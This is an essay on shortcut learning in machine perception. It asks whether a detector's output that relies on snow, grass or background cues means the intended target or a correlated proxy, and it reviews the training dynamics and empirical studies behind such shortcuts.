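# Shortcut Learning in Machine Perception: Does the Detector's Output Mean a Disjunction or a Correlated Proxy?

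## What a detector's output can mean when it relies on the wrong cue

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives right answers on the data used to train and check it, but for a reason its builders did not intend, so the rule fails when conditions change. The clearest cases come from programs that label pictures, such as a detector meant to recognise wolves. The wolves in its training photographs all stood on snow, so the detector learned to output "wolf" for any picture with snow in it, including one of a husky.

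Suppose a wolf detector that responds to snow labels a snowy picture "wolf" when the picture contains no wolf. Most people would call the label a mistake. However, if "wolf" from this detector means that snow is present, the label is true, and only the people who took it to be about animals are mistaken. To choose between these descriptions, we have to decide what the output represents. Philosophers have worked on that kind of question since the late 1970s, mostly in relation to human and animal minds.

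### How labelled examples train a classifier

The wolf detector is an image classifier, a program that takes in a picture as a list of numbers for each pixel's brightness and colour and returns one label from a fixed set. It learns from labelled pictures rather than from a written description of a wolf. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe the usual method in *Deep learning*. Engineers collect a large set of pictures and label each with the right category. For each picture, the program produces a score for every category, a formula measures the distance between those scores and the desired ones, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that distance. After enough pictures, the right category usually gets the highest score.

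The output symbol is the label the detector produces, here the word "wolf", which people or other software then use. The target property is what the builders want that symbol to indicate, here the presence of a wolf. The target property affects training only through the training labels. Any feature of the pictures that helps the scores match those labels reduces the error, and the error is the same whether the match came from the animal or from the ground under it.

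*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify by position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Testing the network on more pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule it had learned.

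Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. A shortcut passes ordinary testing, unlike an overfitted rule, which works on the training pictures but fails on new pictures of the same kind. The photographic example Geirhos and colleagues give is a classifier that recognises cows on grassland but fails on a cow at the beach.

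Snow and grass are spurious correlates, which are features that go with the target property in the collected data but need not do so elsewhere. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace them to two sources. Some correlations already exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do. Others come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on every waterbird picture and no landbird picture. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious. A spurious correlate becomes a shortcut only when a trained model relies on it.

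Steinmann and colleagues add that what counts as spurious depends on the task. If someone wanted to sort the same bird pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's markings would be spurious. To call snow a shortcut is to compare the detector's rule with what its builders wanted, and the result of that comparison is the same whatever the output symbol represents. So the detector's reliance on a shortcut does not by itself show that "wolf" means wolf and is false of the husky.

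### Content, and why a cause does not settle it

The content of a symbol or internal state is what it represents, and this content determines when the symbol or state is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The person's mental state has the content *cat*, but no cat is there, so the state misrepresents the paper.

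The word "wolf" on a detector's screen means wolf to anyone who reads it, but what the internal state that triggers the word represents is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes meaning that rests on an arrangement among people, such as a red octagon meaning "stop", from the content of thoughts, which seems to need no such arrangement. The word on the screen has the first kind of meaning. The builders could have had the program print "category 1" without changing any weights, and the question about the internal state would remain. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) recommends the philosophers' distinction between the vehicle, which is the signal or pattern of activity that does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. In these terms, the label "wolf" names the vehicle but does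 not establish its content.

According to informational semantics, a state means what it carries information about, regardless of what anybody intended. Smoke carries information about fire, and the rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age. Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* developed this idea into a detailed theory. On this view, we could discover what the wolf detector's "wolf" means by recording what goes with it. But this kind of meaning doesn't allow for error. If smoke in the forest means fire in this sense, then there is a fire. Thoughts, however, can be false, and presumably so can a detector's output.

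Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem. Suppose that a person sees a fox far off in bad light and thinks "dog". We would naturally say that the thought means *dog* and is false. But if a thought means whatever causes it, this one means *dog or fox*, since both dogs and foxes in bad light cause it, and the person was right. The same reasoning would make any apparent error correct, because whatever caused the thought would be part of its meaning. The problem is to find a principled reason to exclude foxes from the meaning without already assuming that the thought means *dog*.

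A separate difficulty, the distality problem, is identifying which cause in a chain a perceptual state represents. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates it with a cow. Light from the cow forms a cow-shaped pattern on the retina, which in turn produces a brain state. Both the cow and the pattern reliably cause that state, so we need to explain why it represents a cow and not a cow-shaped pattern. The problem arises even for a perceiver who never confuses cows with anything else, because seeing a cow always involves such a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of causal theories reports no agreed method for separating the causes that determine content from those that do not.

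The wolf detector raises both problems. In Fodor's example, dogs usually cause the thought "dog" and a fox occasionally does, but snow may be the only thing that causes the detector's output. If the animal makes no difference to the output, "wolf or snow scene" is an odd meaning to give it, because the detector doesn't respond to wolves. "Snow" would fit better and should be considered as a separate candidate.

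### Four candidate contents

The output "wolf" might represent any of four things. It might represent the target, a wolf. It might have the disjunctive content *wolf or snow scene*, in which case responding to either is correct. It might have proxy content and represent the correlate, *snow*. Or it might represent a near pattern, a white texture in the image, which is closer to the detector on the causal chain than the snow is.

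The near pattern is a realistic candidate for what the output means. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained the wolf detector to rely on the wrong cue, and they report that it went by snow "or light background at the bottom". A strip of pale sand might therefore have triggered it too. Even if a detector did rely on the animal, we could still ask whether its output meant the wolf or the near pattern, since it too would receive only an arrangement of pixels typical of wolves.

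The candidate meanings have different implications for particular pictures. Suppose the detector outputs "wolf" in each of the following cases, and the snow and the sand both look white in the photograph.

| What "wolf" represents | Wolf on grass | Husky on snow | Husky on pale sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf (target) | true | false | false |
| Wolf or snow scene (disjunction) | true | true | false |
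| Snow (proxy) | false | true | false |
| White texture in the image (near pattern) | false | true | true |

The usual example, a picture of a husky on snow, separates the target from the other three possible meanings but doesn't separate those three from one another. Telling the disjunction from the proxy requires a picture of a wolf without snow.

### Which pictures make the detector fire

The discussion above concerns when an output would be true, and the table below shows when a detector produces it. A photograph can contain a wolf without snow, snow without a wolf, both, or neither. A detector's response profile records which of these combinations make it fire, that is, output "wolf". A detector with a target profile fires whenever there is a wolf, one with a disjunctive profile whenever there is a wolf or snow, one with a proxy profile whenever there is snow, and one with a conjunctive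 profile only when there are both. Each cell lists which of these four profiles make a detector fire for that combination.

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | target, disjunctive, proxy, conjunctive | target, disjunctive |
| No wolf | disjunctive, proxy | none |

Suppose the training photographs come from only two cells, wolves on snow and huskies off it, which is how Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin chose theirs. All four profiles then fire on every wolf and no husky, so all four score perfectly. They would also score perfectly on any number of new photographs from the same two cells.

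A profile gives one of two responses in each of four cells, so there are sixteen possible profiles. The training data fix the response in only two cells, so four profiles remain, which are the four in the table. The labels don't favour the target profile over the other three. If training ends in one of the four, something besides the labels must have determined which, such as the design of the network or how easily it can pick up each cue.

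The two empty cells hold the conflict cases, in which only the target or only the correlate is present. Identifying a detector's profile requires both. If a detector fires on a husky on snow, its profile is disjunctive if it also fires on a wolf on grass, and proxy if it does not. If it does not fire on the husky, its profile is target if it fires on the wolf on grass, and conjunctive if it does not. The table describes pure cases. Real detectors produce graded scores and may fire on most but not all of the pictures in a cell, and real collections usually include a few wolves on grass.

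None of the four candidate contents matches the conjunctive profile. *Wolf on snow* could be added, but a detector with that profile outputs "wolf" only when there is a wolf in the picture. It misses wolves on grass, which is a serious fault, but it never labels a husky "wolf", so the question of whether such an output is false or true of something else doesn't arise.

The table has no separate profile for the near pattern, white texture, because it sorts photographs by what was in front of the camera. If snow always looks white in the photographs and nothing else does, a detector that responds to snow and one that responds to white texture fire in the same cells. Telling them apart would require pictures of pale sand or of snow in deep blue shadow.

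### Response and meaning

Suppose someone collects pictures for all four cells, runs the detector on thousands of them and finds a clean proxy profile. We then know what the detector responds to, but not whether its output for the husky was a mistake. If the output means *wolf*, this is a poor wolf detector, which misrepresents every husky on snow and misses every wolf on grass. But the same measurements also fit an excellent snow detector with a misleading label, whose output means *snow*.

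Simple instruments, like neural networks, can have a gap between what they respond to and what their output means. The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal theories notes that people can use the same column as a thermometer or as a pressure gauge. Someone could know exactly how the mercury responds to each and still not know which one it was measuring.

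Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, find the same gap in neuroscience and computer science, where researchers often say that an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of surface texture, all at once. The standard also leaves no room for error. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. The person's visual states carry as much information about the object as anyone else's, so information alone cannot explain the failed reach as a misrepresentation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply Fodor's problem directly to machine learning. They argue that an internal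 state may covary with distant objects, nearer causes, background conditions and the circumstances that produce errors, and that covariation alone cannot determine which of these is its content.

An engineer can use the detector's response profile to predict which photographs will set it off. But calling some of the outputs errors and reporting an accuracy also require a standard of correctness, which the profile does not contain. In practice, the standard comes from the labels the builders chose. Those labels are a good standard for deciding whether to use the detector, but they leave open whether the detector's own state has the content *wolf*, or any content at all. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, treat this last point as a separate task for a theory, which has to explain why a state represents anything as well as why it represents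 one thing and not another.

People confuse what a detector's output correlates with and what it means because the two would be the same if the simplest form of informational semantics were true. A complete record of the output's correlations would then settle its meaning. If that record showed that the "wolf" output tracked snow rather than wolves, "wolf" would mean snow, or else white texture, which correlates with the output at least as closely. The "wolf" output for a husky photographed in snow would therefore be true.

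## How training produces a detector that relies on a shortcut

When every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow and no husky does, the details of training, not the labels, determine which response profile the detector learns. Detectors often rely on a correlate such as snow even when the training data include a few cases that contradict the correlation.

A correlated feature can enter the data without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a team downloads photographs of wolves, mostly taken in winter, and of huskies, mostly taken in gardens. The team labels each picture with the animal and records nothing about the ground, then splits the pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so snow appears with wolves equally often in both.

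### The loss when target and correlate agree in 95 of 100 images

Suppose 95 of 100 training photographs show a wolf on snow or a husky off it, and the other five show a wolf off snow or a husky on it. A rule that uses only snow gets 95 right, and a rule that uses the animal gets all 100.

Training lowers the loss, a measure of how far the detector's scores are from the labels, rather than directly maximising the number of right answers. With the common logistic loss, each image adds log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score in favour of the correct label. The margin is negative when the detector is wrong and large when it is confidently right. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss. Each image's influence on the weights is scaled by 1/(1 + e^m), which is one half at a margin of zero and approaches zero as the margin grows.

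A simple example is a detector with two weights, one for snow and one for the animal, both starting at zero. All 100 images push the animal weight up, with a total force of 50. For the snow weight, 95 images push up and five push down, for a net force of 45. If the detector used snow alone, its loss would be lowest when snow contributed a margin of log 19, or about 2.9. At that margin, the 95 weak upward pushes balance the five strong downward ones.

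| State of the detector | Total loss | Net force on snow weight | Net force on animal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.3 | 45 | 50 |
| Uses snow alone, as well as possible | 19.9 | 0 | 9.5 |

Using snow alone therefore removes about 70% of the loss. Only the exceptions push the detector away from snow, and training's push towards using the animal falls to about a fifth of what it was.

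However, this tiny detector would still come to rely more on the animal than on the snow. Its weight on the animal would grow slightly faster from the start and keep growing, while its weight on the snow levelled off. A correlate that is right 95% of the time therefore does not by itself explain a shortcut. Real networks differ from this example because one cue can be much easier to extract than the other, and because they can fit the exceptions in other ways, such as by memorising them.

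### Why some cues are easier to learn

A network's design affects which rules it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that the network that distinguished stars from moons by position was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used that shortcut.

Training also has a simplicity bias, a tendency to produce networks that compute simple functions of their inputs. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) count a feature as simpler if a boundary based on that feature alone needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the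 digit, and swapping the vehicles at random did not change their scores. The vehicles were also useful for telling the classes apart, since a network trained on them alone reached 95.4%.

Shah and colleagues then weakened the simple feature so that it could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each complex feature could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 95% of new examples right. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex features perfectly from the same number of examples.

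*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). The researchers made pictures containing a circle and a square, varied the sizes of the shapes, and let the colour of each shape give evidence about the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may be why networks often rely on backgrounds such as snow, which fill much of a photograph, rather than on the animal. In related tests on synthetic data, linear models showed little bias towards more available features, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced the bias and further layers increased it.

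Recent theory connects a feature's availability to how fast a network learns it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output for others. The kernel splits what a network learns into features, each with a number, its eigenvalue, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues faster. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that features shared by larger clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. Wolves on snow form a much larger cluster than wolves on grass, so the network learns the features shared by wolves on snow first.

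According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), for a model to learn the correlate faster than the target feature early in training, the correlate's strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the target's strength, where α is the share of images in which the correlate agrees with the label. If they agree in 95 of 100 images, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the correlate needs to be only about 11% stronger than the target to be learned faster.

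### How learning one cue slows the other

Once a network has learned the correlate, it classifies most training images by a large margin, so those images contribute only small gradients to any weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line separated the classes, a network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the researchers shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Longer training and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not restore the curve.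 The paper also proves, for two coupled features in a simplified linear model of a network, that increasing the strength of the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Even after a network classifies every training image correctly, gradient descent keeps increasing the margins. In a linear model, it moves towards the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every image a margin of at least 1. Suppose two equally strong cues always agree. A weight of 1 on either cue would be enough, but a weight of one half on each gives the same margin and halves the sum of squares. Training therefore leads the model to use both cues.

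In the examples that are exceptions, the two cues point to different labels. If the model had no other inputs, the large-margin rule would use the target alone. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show how irrelevant detail in the inputs changes this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers. One number always gave the correct label. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and the other 298 were random noise.

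The model classified every training example correctly, but it got fewer than 40% right on new data in which the correlate was usually wrong, worse than guessing. It had used the correlate for most training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that the large-margin rule depends more on the correlate than on the target if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the correlate is large enough. Under these conditions, the smallest weights that satisfy all the margins include a small weight on the large correlate and corrections for the individual exceptions. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

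Shah and colleagues reached a nearly opposite conclusion about margins. In their datasets, a large-margin boundary would have used all the features, but training produced a small-margin boundary that used only the simplest. Puli and colleagues' theorem is about linear models, whereas the networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments were nonlinear. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network can still favour the shortcut when training limits its margins. Training toward large margins is probably one of several causes of shortcuts.

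### The XOR theorem

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse how a correlate competes with a harder target from the start of training. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the correlate, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of inputs. The remaining numbers are random.

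The network has two layers. Each unit in the first computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The second layer multiplies each unit's output by a weight and averages the results. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers together, using a fresh batch of examples at each step. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that such a network can learn XOR from a number of examples roughly proportional to d when there is no correlate.

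LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a strong enough correlate prevents this. After about as many steps as it would need to learn XOR alone, the network's accuracy is close to 100% when the correlate agrees with the label and close to 0% when it doesn't, and it approaches those limits as d grows.

The proof follows the weights through training:

1. Very early, each unit's weight on the correlate takes the same sign as its output weight, so every active unit pushes the output towards the correlate's value.
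2. The correlate weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow too, but the boost they get at each step is smaller by a factor of about the square root of d. The network's output soon follows the correlate on almost every input.
3. For the rest of training, the network is confident on the inputs where the correlate is right, so they push only weakly on the weights. The correlate weights still grow, but more slowly, and their size now exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

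The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the inputs get longer, whereas the photograph example keeps them at 5%. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and a simplified calculation. In a simulation with 100 inputs and exceptions in 10% of examples, the XOR weights stayed suppressed. When exceptions were common enough, the correlate weights grew and then shrank, and several units began to learn XOR around step 500. The network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly, using separate groups of units for the two cues, but it never fully unlearned the correlate.

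The simplified calculation covers a single unit. Its margin from the correlate settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is log 19 for λ = 0.05, as in the photograph example. The XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ). The rate is about 0.28 with five exceptions in 100, 0.09 with one in 100 and 0.014 with one in 1,000. In this idealised case, the target always eventually overtakes the correlate, so whether the finished detector relies on a shortcut depends partly on when training stops.

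The theorem shows that competition can produce a shortcut without memorising, since the network trains on fresh examples at every step. It is less clear how much the theorem explains about photograph classifiers. The proof covers a two-layer network with inputs of +1 and −1, one target and one correlate, and LaBonte and Muthukumar expect that extending it to deeper networks would be difficult. *Complexity Matters* (2024) provides some experimental support. It reports that networks learned the target more slowly when the correlate was stronger or simpler, that separate subnetworks formed for the two, and that the correlate remained after the network had fully learned the target.

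Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD on small batches favours the target. They model training examples as players in a game, each strengthening either the part of the network that computes the target or the part that computes the shortcut. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. The small-batch result need not conflict with the XOR theorem, which requires very large batches. Li and colleagues also assume that the two parts of the network already exist, while LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights.

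### Whether the learner is at fault

One objection to calling reliance on a shortcut a failure is that the shortcut fits the training data. If wolves and snow always appear together, no learner could tell from the pictures which one its builders wanted it to detect. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) extends this argument to data in which the shortcut sometimes fails. It treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, counting both the bits needed to describe a rule and the bits needed to correct its predictions. The rule takes a fixed number of bits, while the corrections take more as the number of images grows. In a small dataset, a simple but imperfect rule can therefore give a shorter description than a complex, accurate one, and Marty and colleagues say that relying on it "is not a failure of the learner".

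In the example with five exceptions per 100 images, correcting the snow rule takes about 0.29 bits per image, while a perfect animal rule needs no corrections. If the animal rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would become the better choice after about 3,500 images. With one exception per 100, this would happen after about 12,400 images.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched from one feature to another closely matched the predicted sizes across test conditions (correlation 0.976). With more data, the networks first switched from colour to the digit's shape. When complex watermarks could improve predictions further, networks given still more data switched from shape to the watermarks, which were as unreliable as colour outside the training data.

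The defence works when the correlation is perfect, but it is weaker when there are exceptions. Shah and colleagues' networks had enough examples to learn the complex features, and Puli and colleagues' model could have solved its task with a single weight. In both cases the data contradicted the correlate-only rule, and the model could have learned a better one. Puli and colleagues also reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks by changing the loss to discourage very large margins, without changing the data. The training method is therefore partly responsible. The presence of exceptions also matters for what "wolf" means, because only a detector trained with them has been corrected for following snow.

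### What larger models and datasets change

Training on more varied data helps if it adds conflict cases, where the shortcut and the correct label disagree. Increasing the size of the dataset alone is less certain to help, because a larger dataset gathered in the same way has the same proportion of conflict cases, even if that proportion is zero. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that very large datasets still contained systematic biases.

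Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures to text descriptions. In one test, the models had to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the correlate. In another, they had to tell city cars from country cars, with the background and a nearby object as correlates. The study measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of target and correlates it handles worst. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean that greater scale always went with better accuracy.

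| | Overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph test | Worst group, one correlate | Worst group, two correlates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Training data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The models differed in many ways besides size, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that matched on every other property tracked. On average, the larger versions scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower in worst-group accuracy on the cars. The results varied a lot, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 comparisons and falling in 13. Model size correlated with better accuracy mainly on pictures where the background and object fitted the car, which suggests that larger models were partly getting better at using context.

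Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on the cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Some of this gap may have other causes because the averages come from different sets of models, though Sarridis and colleagues credit the filtering alone. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion weights, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

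*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures on 124 kinds of misleading correlation. Even the best models of the time often relied on these correlations. Further training on artificial examples helped the models do better on kinds of correlation they had not seen, but lowered their overall performance.

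## Snow, grass and texture: shortcuts in photograph classifiers

Most of the best-known examples of shortcut learning come from research laboratories, though people often retell them as failures of products in use. Researchers built the most famous one, the wolf detector, to fail. A staged example shows that a classifier can learn a shortcut. To find out how much shortcuts matter in practice, researchers have to test models that were not designed to fail, and those models usually use both the object and its surroundings.

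### Wolves on snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations of a model's outputs help people notice that the model is bad. They picked 20 training photographs by hand so that snow perfectly predicted the label. The classifier was a linear model that took its input from an early layer of a pretrained Google network. Early layers mostly register local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, so the classifier probably had little chance of learning what a wolf's face looks like. On 60 further photographs, the animal's colour, position and pose did not affect the classifier's label.

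The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The other two were conflict cases, a husky on snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky". The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with explanations marking the parts that had most influenced each label, and asked again.

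| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped a great deal, but the sample was small. No comparison group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may come from looking at the same ten pictures again. The experiment also doesn't show how often classifiers learn to rely on snow when nobody arranges for them to.

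Retellings tend to omit that the experiment was staged. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay about a similar story, quotes a 2017 article that presents it as an accident, in which a network meant to distinguish dogs from wolves learned to distinguish snow from grass instead.

The original paper also describes a shortcut that the researchers did not plant, in a text classifier rather than an image classifier. They trained it on a public collection of online posts to distinguish those about Christianity from those about atheism. It scored 94% on held-out posts but only 57% on websites about the same two subjects, because the posts contained header lines and author names that revealed the subject. When the researchers removed many such features by hand, accuracy rose to 69% on the websites and fell to 89% on the posts. Someone choosing between the two classifiers by their accuracy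 on held-out posts would therefore have picked the one that did worse on the websites.

### The tank detector

In the tank story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network performs perfectly, even on photographs held back from training, but then fails in the army's own tests. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day and the pictures without tanks on a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

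The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions printed since the early 1990s, none of which traces back to an original report. They differ on whose tanks they were, who ran the project and how the mistake was discovered. Depending on the version, the network relied on the clouds, the shadows, the trees or the way a laboratory developed the film. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

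The most likely origin of the tank story is a question from an audience member. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, in which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin recalled suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody is known to have checked whether he was right. The speaker may have belonged to a group led by Laveen Kanal, which worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs for the US Army in the early 1960s. A 1962 report on that work describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures, so this system would have had trouble using brightness to detect tanks.

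The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, nevertheless has an entry for the tank story, and the reports filed under it include the essay arguing that the story is a legend.

### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Biologists use camera traps, which are fixed outdoors and take a picture when they sense heat or movement. Each camera always points at the same scene, so a classifier trained on its pictures could learn to associate certain animals with certain backgrounds. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used such pictures to measure how well a research model recognizes animals in new places. Their dataset had 57,868 photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a standard network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on different days and on pictures from nine new sites.

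| Share of pictures misclassified | Known sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The known and new sites had a similar mix of species, so differences in species probably don't explain the drop. Reliance on the background may explain part of it. However, the error rate still more than doubled at new sites when cropping removed most of the background. Lighting, camera angle and camera type can also differ between sites. The study therefore established that the classifier did badly in new places, but not that it had been recognising animals by their surroundings.

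Of these cases, the closest to a failure of a system in use comes from the same paper. Beery and colleagues gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For cows in a pasture, the top five labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, they included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also at the water's edge, they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures illustrate the problem but are too few to show how common it is, and "cow" may have ranked sixth where it was missing from the top five.

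People who used such classifiers in the field ran into this problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, report that accuracy sometimes fell "catastrophically" in a new region because the backgrounds changed and the model had never seen some of the species there. Their remedy was to find the animals with a general detector, then train a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still treat the problem as open. *WildIng* (2026) uses the 2018 photographs and a set from the Serengeti to test whether a wildlife recognition model still works when the region changes.

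### Swapped backgrounds

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this in *Noise or Signal* (2020), using ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture. In one version, the background came from a picture of the same class, so a dog went onto another dog's background. In the other, it came from a class chosen at random. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background.

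Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points lower for networks trained only on the nine classes. Networks trained on pictures with the objects removed still classified 40 to 50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Xiao and colleagues searched for the most misleading background for each object. In this worst case, a network named the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. They also estimated that a network needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. This figure counts every picture that the network got right in its original form but wrong once the object was on a random background, so it includes some errors caused by roughly cut-out objects.

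The models in this study were research models and publicly available networks, and nobody had planted the correlation. The effect was much milder than in the wolf experiment. A network that loses 6 to 14 points when the background changes still relies mostly on the object. If a wolf detector behaved this way, we could hardly say that its "wolf" simply meant snow, since the animal would determine the label on most pictures. The pure snow detector is an extreme case that took 20 hand-picked photographs to produce, though its simplicity makes it useful for thinking about meaning.

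More accurate networks were better at classifying pictures from the background alone, but random backgrounds misled them less. Training on randomly swapped backgrounds made a network 17 points more accurate on such pictures but less accurate on ordinary ones. That loss is a reason not to treat all use of background as a fault. People also use context, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden.

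A larger test from November 2026 shows that the effect persists. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled in the gaps, and pasted in other objects that suited the scene more or less well. For example, a finch would be a closer match than a television where another bird had perched. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the worst-matched objects than for the best-matched. Accuracy also fell in CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, so learning from language did not remove the effect. When the picture contained no object, six representative models still named the missing one 13.3% of the time on average, out of 1,000 possible classes.

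On a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes of human surroundings, accuracy instead rose as the match got worse. Bersch and colleagues measured the match by the distances between classes inside trained image classifiers. When they used distances based on a dictionary of word meanings instead, the curve had a different shape.

They also looked inside one network that divides each picture into patches and combines the evidence from them. In some of the pictures it got wrong, many patches still pointed to the right object. Re-ranking the answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures analysed. So a network's output can follow the scene while some of its internal states still carry information about the object. What those states represent may therefore be a separate question from what the output "wolf" represents.

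### Shape against texture

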